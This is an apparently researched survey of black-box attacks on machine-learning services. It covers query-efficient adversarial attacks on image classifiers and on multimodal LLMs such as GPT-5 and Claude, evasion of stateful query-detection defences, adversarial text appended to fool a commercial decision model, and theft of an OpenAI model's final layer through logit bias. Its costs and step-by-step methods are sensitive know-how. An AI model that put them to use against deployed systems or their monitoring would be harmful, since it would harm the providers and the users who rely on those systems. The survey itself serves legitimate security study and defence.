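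Boundary Attack gets little information from the moves it rejects. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that also uses the model's answers to unsuccessful queries. It finds the boundary by bisection, queries a batch of random points around it, and averages the directions to those points, reversing any that didn't lead to the wrong label. The average approximates the boundary's normal. The attack takes a step in that direction, then bisects back to the boundary.

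"HopSkipJumpAttack: A Query-Efficient Decision-Based Attack" tested HopSkipJump against a ResNet-50 classifier on 100 ImageNet images, with a budget of 25,000 queries per image. After 1,000 queries, the median Euclidean distance from the original image was equivalent to changing every color value by about 6 levels on a 0–255 scale, compared with 24 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the equivalent changes were about 0.6 levels for HopSkipJump and 1.8 for Boundary Attack. Untargeted HopSkipJump needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries to make changes as small as those of strong white-box attacks. The targeted version didn't match them within its query budget.

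| Attack | Access | Goal | Network | Budget per image | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | All scores | Any wrong label | Inception-v3 | 384,000 | 88.9% succeed | Up to 384,000 |
| NES (2018) | All scores | Chosen label | Inception-v3 | 1,000,000 | 99.2% succeed | Median 11,550 |
| NES, retested (2018) | All scores | Any wrong label | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 77.8% succeed | Mean 1,735 |
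| Bandits (2018) | All scores | Any wrong label | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 95.4% succeed | Mean 1,117 |
| Square Attack (2019) | All scores | Any wrong label | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 99.7% succeed | Mean 197, median 24 |
| NES (2018) | Top label and its score | Chosen label | Inception-v3 | – | 93.6% succeed | Median 49,624 |
| NES (2018) | Label only | Chosen label | Inception-v3 | – | 90% succeed | Median 2.7 million |
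| Boundary Attack (2017) | Label only | Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | Until progress stops | Changes nearly as small as DeepFool's | Mean 1.2 million |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Label only | Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 25,000 | Half of images changed by at most 0.057 per number | 1,000 |

The last row allows a rough estimate of how much scores help an attacker. HopSkipJump needed a little over 1,000 queries to bring half of its images within the usual limit of 0.05. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed 11 queries to fool the same type of network on half of the images where it succeeded. The two tests used different pictures, but the gap suggests that hiding the scores multiplies the queries needed for an untargeted attack by about a hundred, from a trivial number to a modest one.

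These figures come from classifiers without special defences. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples, makes attacks much less successful. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. With 50,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 11.0% of images at the usual limit on image changes for that dataset. A white-box attack succeeded on only 7.4%, so the low success rate reflects a sturdier model rather than a shortage of queries. Against a defence that only hides the gradients, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries.

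### Where the comparison stands now

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Unlike black-box attacks, these need access to the network's weights. Their results varied significantly with the software library that supplied the attack. The same is probably true of black-box attacks, and the recent figures for those come mainly from the inventors of new methods.

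*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports the lowest query counts. Its attack succeeded on more than 95% of ImageNet images for every network tested, typically with one to three queries. It could use up to 1,000 queries and change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels, compared with about 13 levels in the Square Attack tests. Three queries are too few to estimate a gradient, so the attack must get nearly all its information from work done before the first query.

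Other recent attacks have goals besides a low query count. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses more queries to achieve a higher success rate and a less visible change. In one comparison, it averaged 1,620 queries and succeeded on every image, while a rival called BruSLe averaged 1,509 and succeeded on 98.6%. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports success on every image with a maximum of 3,500 queries, compared with the 10,000 allowed for its competitors. Neither result shows a large fall in query counts since Square Attack. Further reductions may be small for attackers who use only the target's answers, especially in untargeted attacks that see all the scores.

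### Starting from a surrogate

A transfer attack can succeed with its first query if the surrogate's decision boundaries are close enough to the target's. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens, for comparison with ZOO, using surrogates trained on the target's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a one-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.4, eight times the usual ImageNet limit, transferred to the target for 76.1% of images. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which made much smaller changes, transferred for 25.3%. For targeted attacks, the rates were 11.5% and 5.3%, respectively. The surrogates had the same architecture as the target, an advantage an outsider might not have.

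Later researchers improved these rates by attacking several surrogates at once, or by randomly altering the image during the attack so that the result depends less on the quirks of one model. According to Brendel and colleagues, examples built on a group of models had reached success rates of up to 100% in some settings by 2017.

Hybrid attacks combine a surrogate model with queries to the target. Some start from an adversarial example made on the surrogate, or use the surrogate's gradient to choose which directions to try first. Others use queries to improve the surrogate, for instance by training it further on the target's labels, so that the next transferred image is more likely to work.

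The number of queries a hybrid attack saves depends on the transfer rate. Suppose the attacker sends one transferred image and, if it fails, falls back on an attack that takes 1,000 queries. If three in four transferred images succeed, the hybrid averages 1 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 251 queries. If only one in ten succeeds, as with the targeted attacks above, it averages 901. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because the images that fail to transfer tend to be harder to attack. Query counts also leave out the resources needed to train the surrogate, which Andriushchenko and colleagues note are particularly large for ImageNet. An attacker who downloads a suitable model can skip this training.

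*RobustBlack* (2024) uses nine transfer attacks and four query-based ones, some of them hybrids, to test whether surrogates still help when the target is well defended. It starts from the premise that black-box attacks usually succeed against ordinary models, but that researchers had mostly tested the strongest defences against white-box attacks.

### What the experiments leave out

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 attacks on image classifiers and finds that many comparisons between them were unfair. Some researchers gave their own attack a surrogate model but compared it with an older attack that had none. When Suya and colleagues gave one of these older attacks the same help, it did better than the newer attack that had reportedly beaten it. Part of the progress reported in this field may therefore come from giving attackers more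 knowledge.

They also found that researchers had neglected some common situations. Many commercial classifiers return scores for only the top few labels, yet only one of the 164 attacks, a version of NES, was designed for this. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top label's score, and it easily beat NES in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. But an existing attack that used only the label and ignored the score mostly did even better. An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so the figure of 49,624 queries in the table reflects how little work had gone into this case more than how useful such access is.

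Most transfer attacks in the review assume a surrogate trained on the same kind of data as the target, and their success rates fall significantly without that overlap. Owners of commercial models seldom reveal their training data. Researchers also tend to give every transfer attack the same number of local optimisation steps, although some attacks take much less time per step. When Suya and colleagues set a time limit instead, the faster attacks could complete more steps, and some reached higher success rates. In this respect, the published figures understate how often some attacks can succeed.

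The number of queries also varies widely between images, which an average doesn't show. On Inception-v3, Square Attack's mean was eight times its median because a minority of images needed far more queries than the rest. A spammer who needs to get any one of fifty pictures past a filter can use the easiest, but someone who needs a particular picture to pass may have one of the hard ones.

### When some queries cost more than others

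All the counts so far weight queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is wrong for the systems attackers most want to fool, such as filters for malware or forbidden pictures, because each query the filter flags can get the attacker's account throttled or suspended. They found that existing label-only attacks send many queries that would be flagged, which probably makes the attacks ineffective against such filters.

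Boundary Attack adjusts its step size so that about half of its sideways moves stay on the side of the boundary where the classifier is wrong. If the classifier is a filter, it flags the other half. A score-based attack that starts from the forbidden picture has a larger share of its queries flagged, because the filter flags every query until one gets through. Even at Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50, the filter would flag ten.

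An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by sending more queries overall. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere among 128 positions on a line between an allowed image and a forbidden one. Bisection finds it in seven queries, of which three or four are flagged on average. An attacker who starts at the allowed end and moves one position at a time has only one query flagged but sends about 64 in total. If a flagged query counts as much as 100 others, the weighted total is about 354 for bisection and 164 for the step-by-step search. If all queries count equally, the total for bisection is about one-ninth of that for the step-by-step search.

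Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks along these lines. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, while others needed far more, and the team left the design of efficient attacks under realistic costs as an open problem. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, says that a few hundred flagged queries remain and argues that this is still plenty to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposed a search that tests points closer to the allowed side than bisection does, and a way of estimating the boundary's normal mostly from unflagged queries. These changes lowered the total cost or the size of the perturbation by up to 40% in some settings. Cutting a few hundred flagged queries by 40% would still leave well over a hundred.

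### Detecting a series of similar queries

A stateful defence records recent queries and checks whether new ones are too similar to them. It can therefore detect the search for an adversarial example without recognising the example itself. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed such a defence and reported that it stopped the attacks that existed at the time.

The same paper tested attackers who knew about the defence. They could spread their queries further apart, or use query blinding, which means transforming each image before sending it so that the queries look less alike. Both changes make the answers less informative, because a slope measured over a long distance or through a distorted image is less accurate. The paper allowed these attackers up to five million queries per image.

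*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that later attacks, which adapted to the defence, defeated the published versions it tested. The similarity threshold is part of the difficulty, because a strict one misses attackers who space out their queries and a loose one catches honest customers, who may upload ten shots of the same product or resend a file after an error. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences and showed how detection trades off against false alarms. On a service with a million honest queries a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag a thousand of them.

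A provider that detects attacks by comparing each query with earlier ones has to keep customers' inputs, or at least fingerprints of them, long enough to detect slow attacks. This may conflict with a promise not to store customer data. The defence also doesn't help against a transfer attack that succeeds with its first query, because there is no earlier query to compare it with.

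## Tests of adversarial inputs on commercial APIs

### What changes when the target is a live service

An attacker on a live service faces obstacles that laboratory experiments leave out. The service answers more slowly than a local model, limits how many requests an account can send, and charges for each one. It may also compress, resize or filter inputs in ways the provider doesn't document. Many services return only a few scores, and some round them. If a service reports probabilities to two decimal places, an attacker can't see that a change to the input lowered the score from 0.903 to 0.901.

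Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, estimate that a cloud API typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to respond. A local classifier on a GPU can answer more than 100 queries a second. At one second per answer, an attack that sends 1,000 queries one after another takes about 17 minutes, compared with 10 seconds or less on a local model.

An attacker can shorten the attack by sending queries in parallel, up to the service's rate limit. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the limits of three commercial services. The table below applies these limits to an attack of 10,000 queries and to one of 1.2 million, the laboratory average for Boundary Attack. Every row except the first is for an attacker who sends enough requests in parallel to reach the limit.

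| Limit on speed | 10,000 queries | 1.2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, 1 second each | 2.8 hours | 14 days |
| Azure Face, free: 20 a minute | 8.3 hours | 42 days |
| Azure Face, paid: 10 a second | 17 minutes | 33 hours |
| Face++, paid: about 3 a second | 56 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Amazon Rekognition, face detection: 25 to 100 a second | 2 to 7 minutes | 3 to 13 hours |

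On a paid account, these limits hardly slow an attack of a few thousand queries, but they seriously hinder the early label-only attacks, which needed a million queries or more for a single image. Face++ also sells extra capacity, so attackers can overcome part of the barrier by paying.

Wu and colleagues describe two ways to send queries in parallel but don't report how much time either saves. The first is to attack several images at once, which requires no change to the attack. If each query takes one second, ten attacks of 1,000 queries would take about 17 minutes in parallel instead of nearly three hours. The second is to send queries for a single image in parallel, which is harder. An attack that averages many random directions can send a whole batch at once, but Square Attack would need a redesign because each query depends on the answer to the previous one.

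Attacking one image with 1,000 queries costs about a dollar at the typical price Wu and colleagues give, $1 per 1,000 requests. An experiment on 1,000 images with the same number of queries for each would cost about $1,000, which is one reason researchers mostly use local models. Where the provider charges by the token, an attack that uses fewer queries can cost more if it draws longer answers, as *SNAPRAG* (2026) found for one attack.

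### Image classifiers

Wu and colleagues argue that local tests give attackers information they wouldn't have against a real service. In a typical local test, the attack changes the neural network's input directly. A customer of a cloud service uploads an image file, which the service decodes and resizes before passing it to the network. The low query counts reported above for Square Attack and Bandits come from such local tests.

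One difference is that customers usually send JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the attacker's changes. Another is that an image file can hold only pixel values from 0 to 255, while a local program will also accept values such as −5 or 260. According to Wu and colleagues, the Bandits attack used such out-of-range values, which inflated its success rate.

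Resizing probably matters most. An attacker who changes an image after it has been shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels knows the network's input size and has far fewer values to search. Against a cloud service, the attacker has to change the original image, and many of its pixels may have no effect. For example, if the service shrinks a 1,120 by 1,120 pixel image to 224 by 224 with bilinear interpolation, it computes each new pixel from at most four neighbouring old ones. Each new pixel replaces a block of 25, so at least 21 of the 25 don't affect the result, and an attacker who measures their gradients gets zero.

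Wu and colleagues measured the combined effect by running three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with at most 1,000 queries per picture and the usual limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of pictures whether it attacked a local model or an API. Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries through the API than on the local model. Bandits, which relies on estimated gradients, succeeded far less often through the API.

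The API in this experiment appears to have been DeepAPI, a service that Wu and colleagues built to run three standard classifiers. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the same kind of network classifies the uploaded files, but the results are weak evidence of how well commercial classifiers resist attack.

Tests on commercial classifiers have produced much higher success rates. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports a surrogate-based attack that used two queries per image and succeeded more than 90% of the time on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked four image-labelling services without a surrogate, using only the top label. Their attack starts from a pattern based on the image's mix of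 coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries, and then reverses patches of it to see which reversals help.

With the 0.05 limit, the attack succeeded on 100% of images on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent. It averaged about 20 queries, which cost roughly two cents at $1 per 1,000. An older label-only attack, ADBA, succeeded on 33% to 83% of images, depending on the service. The team compared their method only with ADBA because of the price of API calls.

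These results don't refute Wu and colleagues, who tested older attacks that make finer changes. Large patches probably survive shrinking and compression better. More surprisingly, the commercial services were easier to fool than a laboratory classifier, ResNet-50, on which the new attack succeeded for only 55% of images within 50 queries. This may be because labelling services choose from many overlapping tags, so a small change may be enough to replace "dog" with "puppy" at the top of the list. If the test counted such swaps as successes, the success rates overstate how often the services made a serious mistake.

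### Multimodal models

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked three commercial models that accept images and return only text. Their targeted attack, VISTA, tries to make the model describe a picture as something else. In one example, a model shown a slightly altered photograph of a panda describes a dog.

VISTA uses its queries to find which parts of a picture the model relies on. It first asks for a description of the original. Then it covers a small patch with grey and asks three questions about the result: one neutral, one about whether the false subject is present, and one that suggests it is. Repeating the three questions for 40 patches brings the total to 1 + 3 × 40 = 121 queries. VISTA then uses the gradients of eight surrogate vision models to compute changes to the picture, concentrating them where covering a patch altered the answers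 most. Each pixel value may change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

The 121 queries cost about $0.15 per image on GPT-5 and $0.21 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The whole attack took about nine minutes per image. The table compares its success rates, each measured on 100 image pairs, with those of other methods.

| Method | Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
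|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 121 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| AttackVLM | About 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| VISTA, probing a local model | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, probing the target | 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| VISTA, probing the target | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| VISTA, probing the target | 361 | 96% | 87% | 71% |

AttackVLM, an older method, starts from an image made on a surrogate and improves it with gradients estimated from the target's answers. It almost never worked with 121 queries, while VISTA succeeded on most images with the same number. The safety of a query limit depends on the best method an attacker could use within it, so a provider that judged the risk from AttackVLM might wrongly conclude that 800 queries per image are harmless.

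The gap also fits the earlier calculation that about a hundred random directions reveal very little of an image's gradient. VISTA uses the gradients of its surrogates, so it doesn't need to estimate the image's gradient.

The comparison isn't entirely fair even with equal query budgets, because AttackVLM used one surrogate and VISTA used eight. M-Attack, which also used several surrogates, matched VISTA on GPT-5 and came close on Gemini without querying the target, so better surrogates probably explain most of the gap between AttackVLM and VISTA on these two models. On Claude, choosing where to change the picture mattered much more. Without this step, VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 19%.

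But the attacker doesn't need the target to make that choice. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested a version that sent all 121 queries to Qwen3-VL, running on their own hardware, and nothing to the target until the image was ready. It succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64% of images. Querying the target added four to six percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 images per model. The local version takes about as long, has no API bill, and gives the provider no series of similar queries to detect.

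These success rates depend on a lenient standard. An attack counted as a success if an automated judge scored the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture at 0.3 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters who checked 300 answers agreed with the judge 94% of the time, so answers that pass do broadly fit the false subject. With a threshold of 0.7, the version that probes the target succeeded on 45% of images on GPT-5, 40% on Gemini and 11% on Claude. These lower rates are closer to what an attacker who needs a close match should expect, while the higher ones apply if the attacker only wants the picture misdescribed.

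When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy halved the permitted change to 8 brightness levels, the attack success rate fell to 82% on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude.

Ordinary preprocessing offered less protection than Wu and colleagues' results might suggest. In a test of 50 images on GPT-5, JPEG compression left the success rate at 90% to 96%, compared with 94% without compression. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduced it to 56%. The team also uploaded 100 altered images by hand through the models' web pages, and 92% worked. The same version of the attack averaged 79% in the main test, so the images they selected may have been easier.

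### A text-decision model

Unlike VISTA, which relied mostly on surrogates, *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) relied entirely on queries to its target, Jev. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that makes decisions about text. A developer sends it a document and a question, such as whether a news story is about sports, and Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. It takes about 0.3 seconds to respond and costs about four cents per million input tokens.

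The attacker controls only the document and adds at most 32 tokens of text to the end. This text can't contain any word that names the subject of the question, so the correct answer stays the same. The attack keeps the 16 best candidate texts found so far, makes 64 new ones by changing a few words at random, and queries Jev to see which raise the probability of the wrong answer. A simple program makes these edits faster than Jev can answer, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for or pay for a second language model.

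The first study used emails, and the task was to decide whether each one mentioned a machine learning course. Liu, Wang and Xiao ran 28 searches on nine emails, and 11 of the searches changed a correct "yes" to a "no". The 28 searches took 47,183 queries and cost $2.48, or about 19,000 queries per dollar, compared with 1,000 at the typical image-classifier price. With six to eight requests running in parallel, the attack sent about 65,000 queries an hour. All the email searches would take about 45 minutes at that rate.

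Each success took about 4,300 queries and cost 23 cents on average, including the searches that failed. The researchers learned from the early searches which kinds of text made good starting points, and they used this to prepare new texts for the last 12 searches. Six of those succeeded, compared with five of the first 16. An attacker with experience of a model may therefore need fewer queries than the average.

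The second study covered nine public datasets, including news stories, patents and court decisions, and targeted only documents that Jev had classified correctly and with confidence. With up to 2,000 queries per document, the attack succeeded on 58 of 180 documents and cost about $52 in total. Success rates ranged from 5% to 65% across the datasets. Most successes came after more than 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising at the 2,000-query limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more.

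Queries were essential to these results. Liu, Wang and Xiao first tried common tricks that tell the model what to answer, and none changed a correct decision in 10,240 tests on emails. They also compared search methods on three of the emails, with 1,500 queries for each. Two methods that used the returned probabilities each changed the decision on one email. A search that made random edits and ignored the probabilities never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07.

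As with image scores, the probabilities showed which edits helped while the decision stayed the same. The comparison doesn't prove that a label-only attack on Jev would fail, because there might be a better method than random editing.

Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01, which gave little protection. For emails with added text, the probabilities varied between identical requests by a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, so the noise hid small changes more than the rounding did. To handle the noise, the attack queried each apparent success three more times and accepted it only if at least two of the three answers were wrong. Of the 58 successes on the nine datasets, 50 also worked in at least six of ten later repeats.

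An attacker can also use one search to attack many documents. For each dataset, Liu, Wang and Xiao looked for one piece of text that worked on ten documents at once. They tested up to 5,000 candidates, which took up to about 50,000 queries, or about 46 minutes at the speed of the email searches. They then added the winning texts to documents they hadn't used in the search and changed 114 of 264 decisions (43%) without searching again. Some texts also worked on other questions. One found on scientific papers changed 90% to 100% of decisions in five other datasets, although the average across all pairs of datasets was 18%.

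### Comparing cost and success

| Test | Access | Queries to the target | Price | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, Wu and colleagues | Scores | Up to 1,000 per image | Up to about $1 per image at a typical commercial price | 8 to 33 minutes per 1,000 queries, one at a time | About 5% for SimBA; Square Attack and Bandits well below their local rates |
| VISTA, probing the target, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Text only | 121 per image | $0.15 to $0.21 per image | About 9 minutes per image | 70% to 97% |
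| VISTA, probing a local model | None needed before the attack | 0 | No API charge | About 9 minutes per image | 64% to 93% |
| Jev, emails, Liu, Wang and Xiao | Probabilities, rounded to 0.01 | 47,183 for 28 searches | $2.48, or about 9 cents per search | 1.5 to 2.6 minutes per 2,000 queries | 11 of 28 searches |
| Jev, nine datasets | Probabilities, rounded to 0.01 | Up to 2,000 per document | About $52 for 180 documents | About 2 minutes per 2,000 queries | 58 of 180 documents |

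The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the image-classifier attacks counted any wrong label as a success, while VISTA needed a particular false description and the attack on Jev needed one particular wrong answer. None of these attacks costs more than about a dollar per attempt or takes much more than half an hour, so neither cost nor time would stop an attacker who wants a few successes.

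Access to scores doesn't predict success in this table, since VISTA had the least informative answers and the highest success rates. It could compensate by using open vision models that respond to pictures in much the same way as the commercial ones. Without such a surrogate, the attack on Jev needed more than ten times as many queries per attempt, which was affordable because each query had a low price.

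### What researchers' tests can't show

These success rates apply to the model versions tested. Providers update their models, sometimes without notice, and an altered image or text that works today may fail after an update. The attacker would then have to pay for a new search. An update could also make a model easier to fool. Models available at the same time can also differ widely, as with M-Attack, which had success rates of 96% on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

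The tests also don't show how long a criminal's account would last. Researchers typically attack a few hundred inputs using accounts in their own names, and a provider has little reason to treat them like fraudsters. Liu, Wang and Xiao reported their findings to TypeSafe before publication. A criminal would need to keep an attack going for as long as it made money, and would have to pay for a new account after each suspension.

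Researchers can test published defences, but these may differ from the ones that providers use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran their image attack against Blacklight, a stateful defence. They avoided detection every time by adding random noise to each query, whereas Blacklight caught the older attacks in at least 95% of cases. A commercial provider can also use information that Blacklight doesn't have, such as payment details, account age and the customer's usual queries.

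The inputs may be unrepresentative as well. Most of the image tests used ordinary photographs, and a criminal gains nothing from a wrong label on a picture of a dog. A business that uses a model to screen payments or uploads may add its own rules or human checks, so fooling the model once doesn't necessarily get the input accepted. Asking the model the same question in another form can also help detect attacks. Jev can answer either a true-or-false question or a choice between named options, and the texts that changed the first kind of answer in 31 of 33 repeat queries on emails changed the second kind in only one. Comparing the two answers would have exposed most of these attacks, although Liu, Wang and Xiao found that a separate search could find texts that changed the second kind of answer. They didn't report a search for a text that changes both at once.

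## Experiments in copying models and data through commercial APIs

### Simple models on Amazon and BigML

A copied model or stolen document stays valuable for longer than an adversarial input, which gets an attacker one wrong answer and may stop working after the next model update. By 2016, Amazon, BigML and other companies let customers upload data, train a small model on it and, on some services, charge other people for its predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether someone who bought predictions could also copy the model. They trained models in their own accounts and copied them using only the prediction APIs.

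The Amazon models used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs as a linear model does and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

An attacker who sees the probability p can recover the total w·x + b, because it equals ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. For example, a probability of 0.88 means the total was about 2. The attacker can then copy the model like any linear model, in d + 1 queries.

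The BigML models were decision trees, which sort each input through a series of tests, such as whether a loan applicant is over 40, until it reaches an endpoint. An attacker can't get the tests directly from an equation, but can tell which endpoint an input reached because the confidence score usually differs from one endpoint to the next. The attacker can then work out the tests by changing one feature of an input at a time and watching for a new score.

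| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 11 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so the largest attack would have cost between 40 cents and $20.

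The obvious countermeasure was to return labels without confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still make copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries. With 100 times as many queries, the attack that took two and a half minutes on Amazon would take about four hours, which would deter few attackers. These were close copies of small models, whereas recovering a neural network exactly from labels takes billions of queries, as described earlier.

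### The last layer of a production language model

Methods for copying small networks don't work on large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the output layer instead of the input layer. They recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and the width of three others.

Before a language model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a hidden vector, a list of h numbers. The final layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying W by the hidden vector g gives the logits:

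z = W·g

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. One version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. Those 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits, so the logits can't vary freely.

A toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions shows how this gives the model's width away. The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the last three columns of this table:

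| Token | Row of W | Logits for prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Logits for prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Logits for prompt 3, g = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, the third answer is twice the first minus the second. Every later answer will also be a mixture of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the model has two hidden dimensions. If it had three, the third answer would almost certainly not have been a mixture of the first two. In general, the attacker collects answers until new ones are mixtures of earlier ones, which happens once there are more answers than hidden dimensions.

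The first two answers also reveal the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. Placed side by side, they equal W multiplied by a 2 by 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know that matrix, so they can't tell W from other versions of it in different coordinates. Carlini and colleagues prove that queries can't completely remove this ambiguity.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mixture of the others. The attack therefore uses singular values, which measure how much the collected answers vary in each independent direction, and estimates the width from the point where these values drop sharply. The estimate was within one of the correct width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

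No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias, a number that customers can add to any token's logit to make that token more or less likely. With a large enough bias, an attacker can push any four tokens into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely, which serves as a reference. If a token with a bias of 50 gets a log probability 43 higher than the reference token's, its logit without the bias must be 7 lower than the reference token's. Each query reveals four logits in this way.

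To find that a model has a width of 2,048, an attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts and the same number of logits for each prompt. That is about 4.2 million logits, which takes a little over a million queries to collect. OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the results.

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
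| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The queries were cheap because each contained only a few tokens. Two million queries to a typical image classifier would cost about $2,000. Rate limits would be a bigger obstacle than price for an outsider, because at 60 requests a minute, two million queries take 23 days and 40 million take 15 months.

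OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak independently and, spending less than $1,000 on queries, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

An attacker who has this layer still lacks most of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for this one. But a model's width gives competitors a clue to its total size, which OpenAI and Google had chosen to keep secret.

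### What hiding the scores costs customers

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning log probabilities for the text of the customer's own prompt in 2023. Access to those probabilities would have made the attack even cheaper.

Log probabilities have since become scarce, and the newest OpenAI models in Hsiao's comparison return five at most. But the attack depends more on the logit bias than on the scores, as the number of queries it takes to recover one logit shows:

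| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities and a free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Top log probability only, and a bias of 0 or −1 | 1 | 6 bits |
| No log probabilities, and a free choice of bias | 3.7 | 18 bits |

Without log probabilities, the attacker raises and lowers the biases until different tokens become the most likely. This takes about 15 times as many queries as the most efficient method. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much, so finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000 instead of $200, which a rival company could easily afford. All of their attacks need a logit bias, so removing that option from the API stops them, but they warn that other settings, such as temperature, might also reveal logits.

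Some customers use logit bias to restrict a model to permitted answers or to imitate the effect of further training, and others use log probabilities to judge how confident a model is. Log probabilities also let customers check on the provider. Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap test for unannounced model changes that needs a log probability, and Finlayson and colleagues used the leak to detect certain kinds of model update and to identify which model had produced an output. A provider that hides log probabilities to protect its model therefore makes it harder for customers to verify what they are paying for.

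Carlini and colleagues suggest several narrower defences. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of tokens that the model can't produce, which blocks the attack and keeps some of the feature's uses. It could forbid customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, but the $2,000 attack would still work. It could add noise to the scores, but that makes them less useful to everyone. It could also limit how many biased queries anyone sends about the same prompt. But to stop an attacker from splitting the work between accounts, the provider would have to pool records of all its customers' queries, which raises the same privacy problem as stateful detection.

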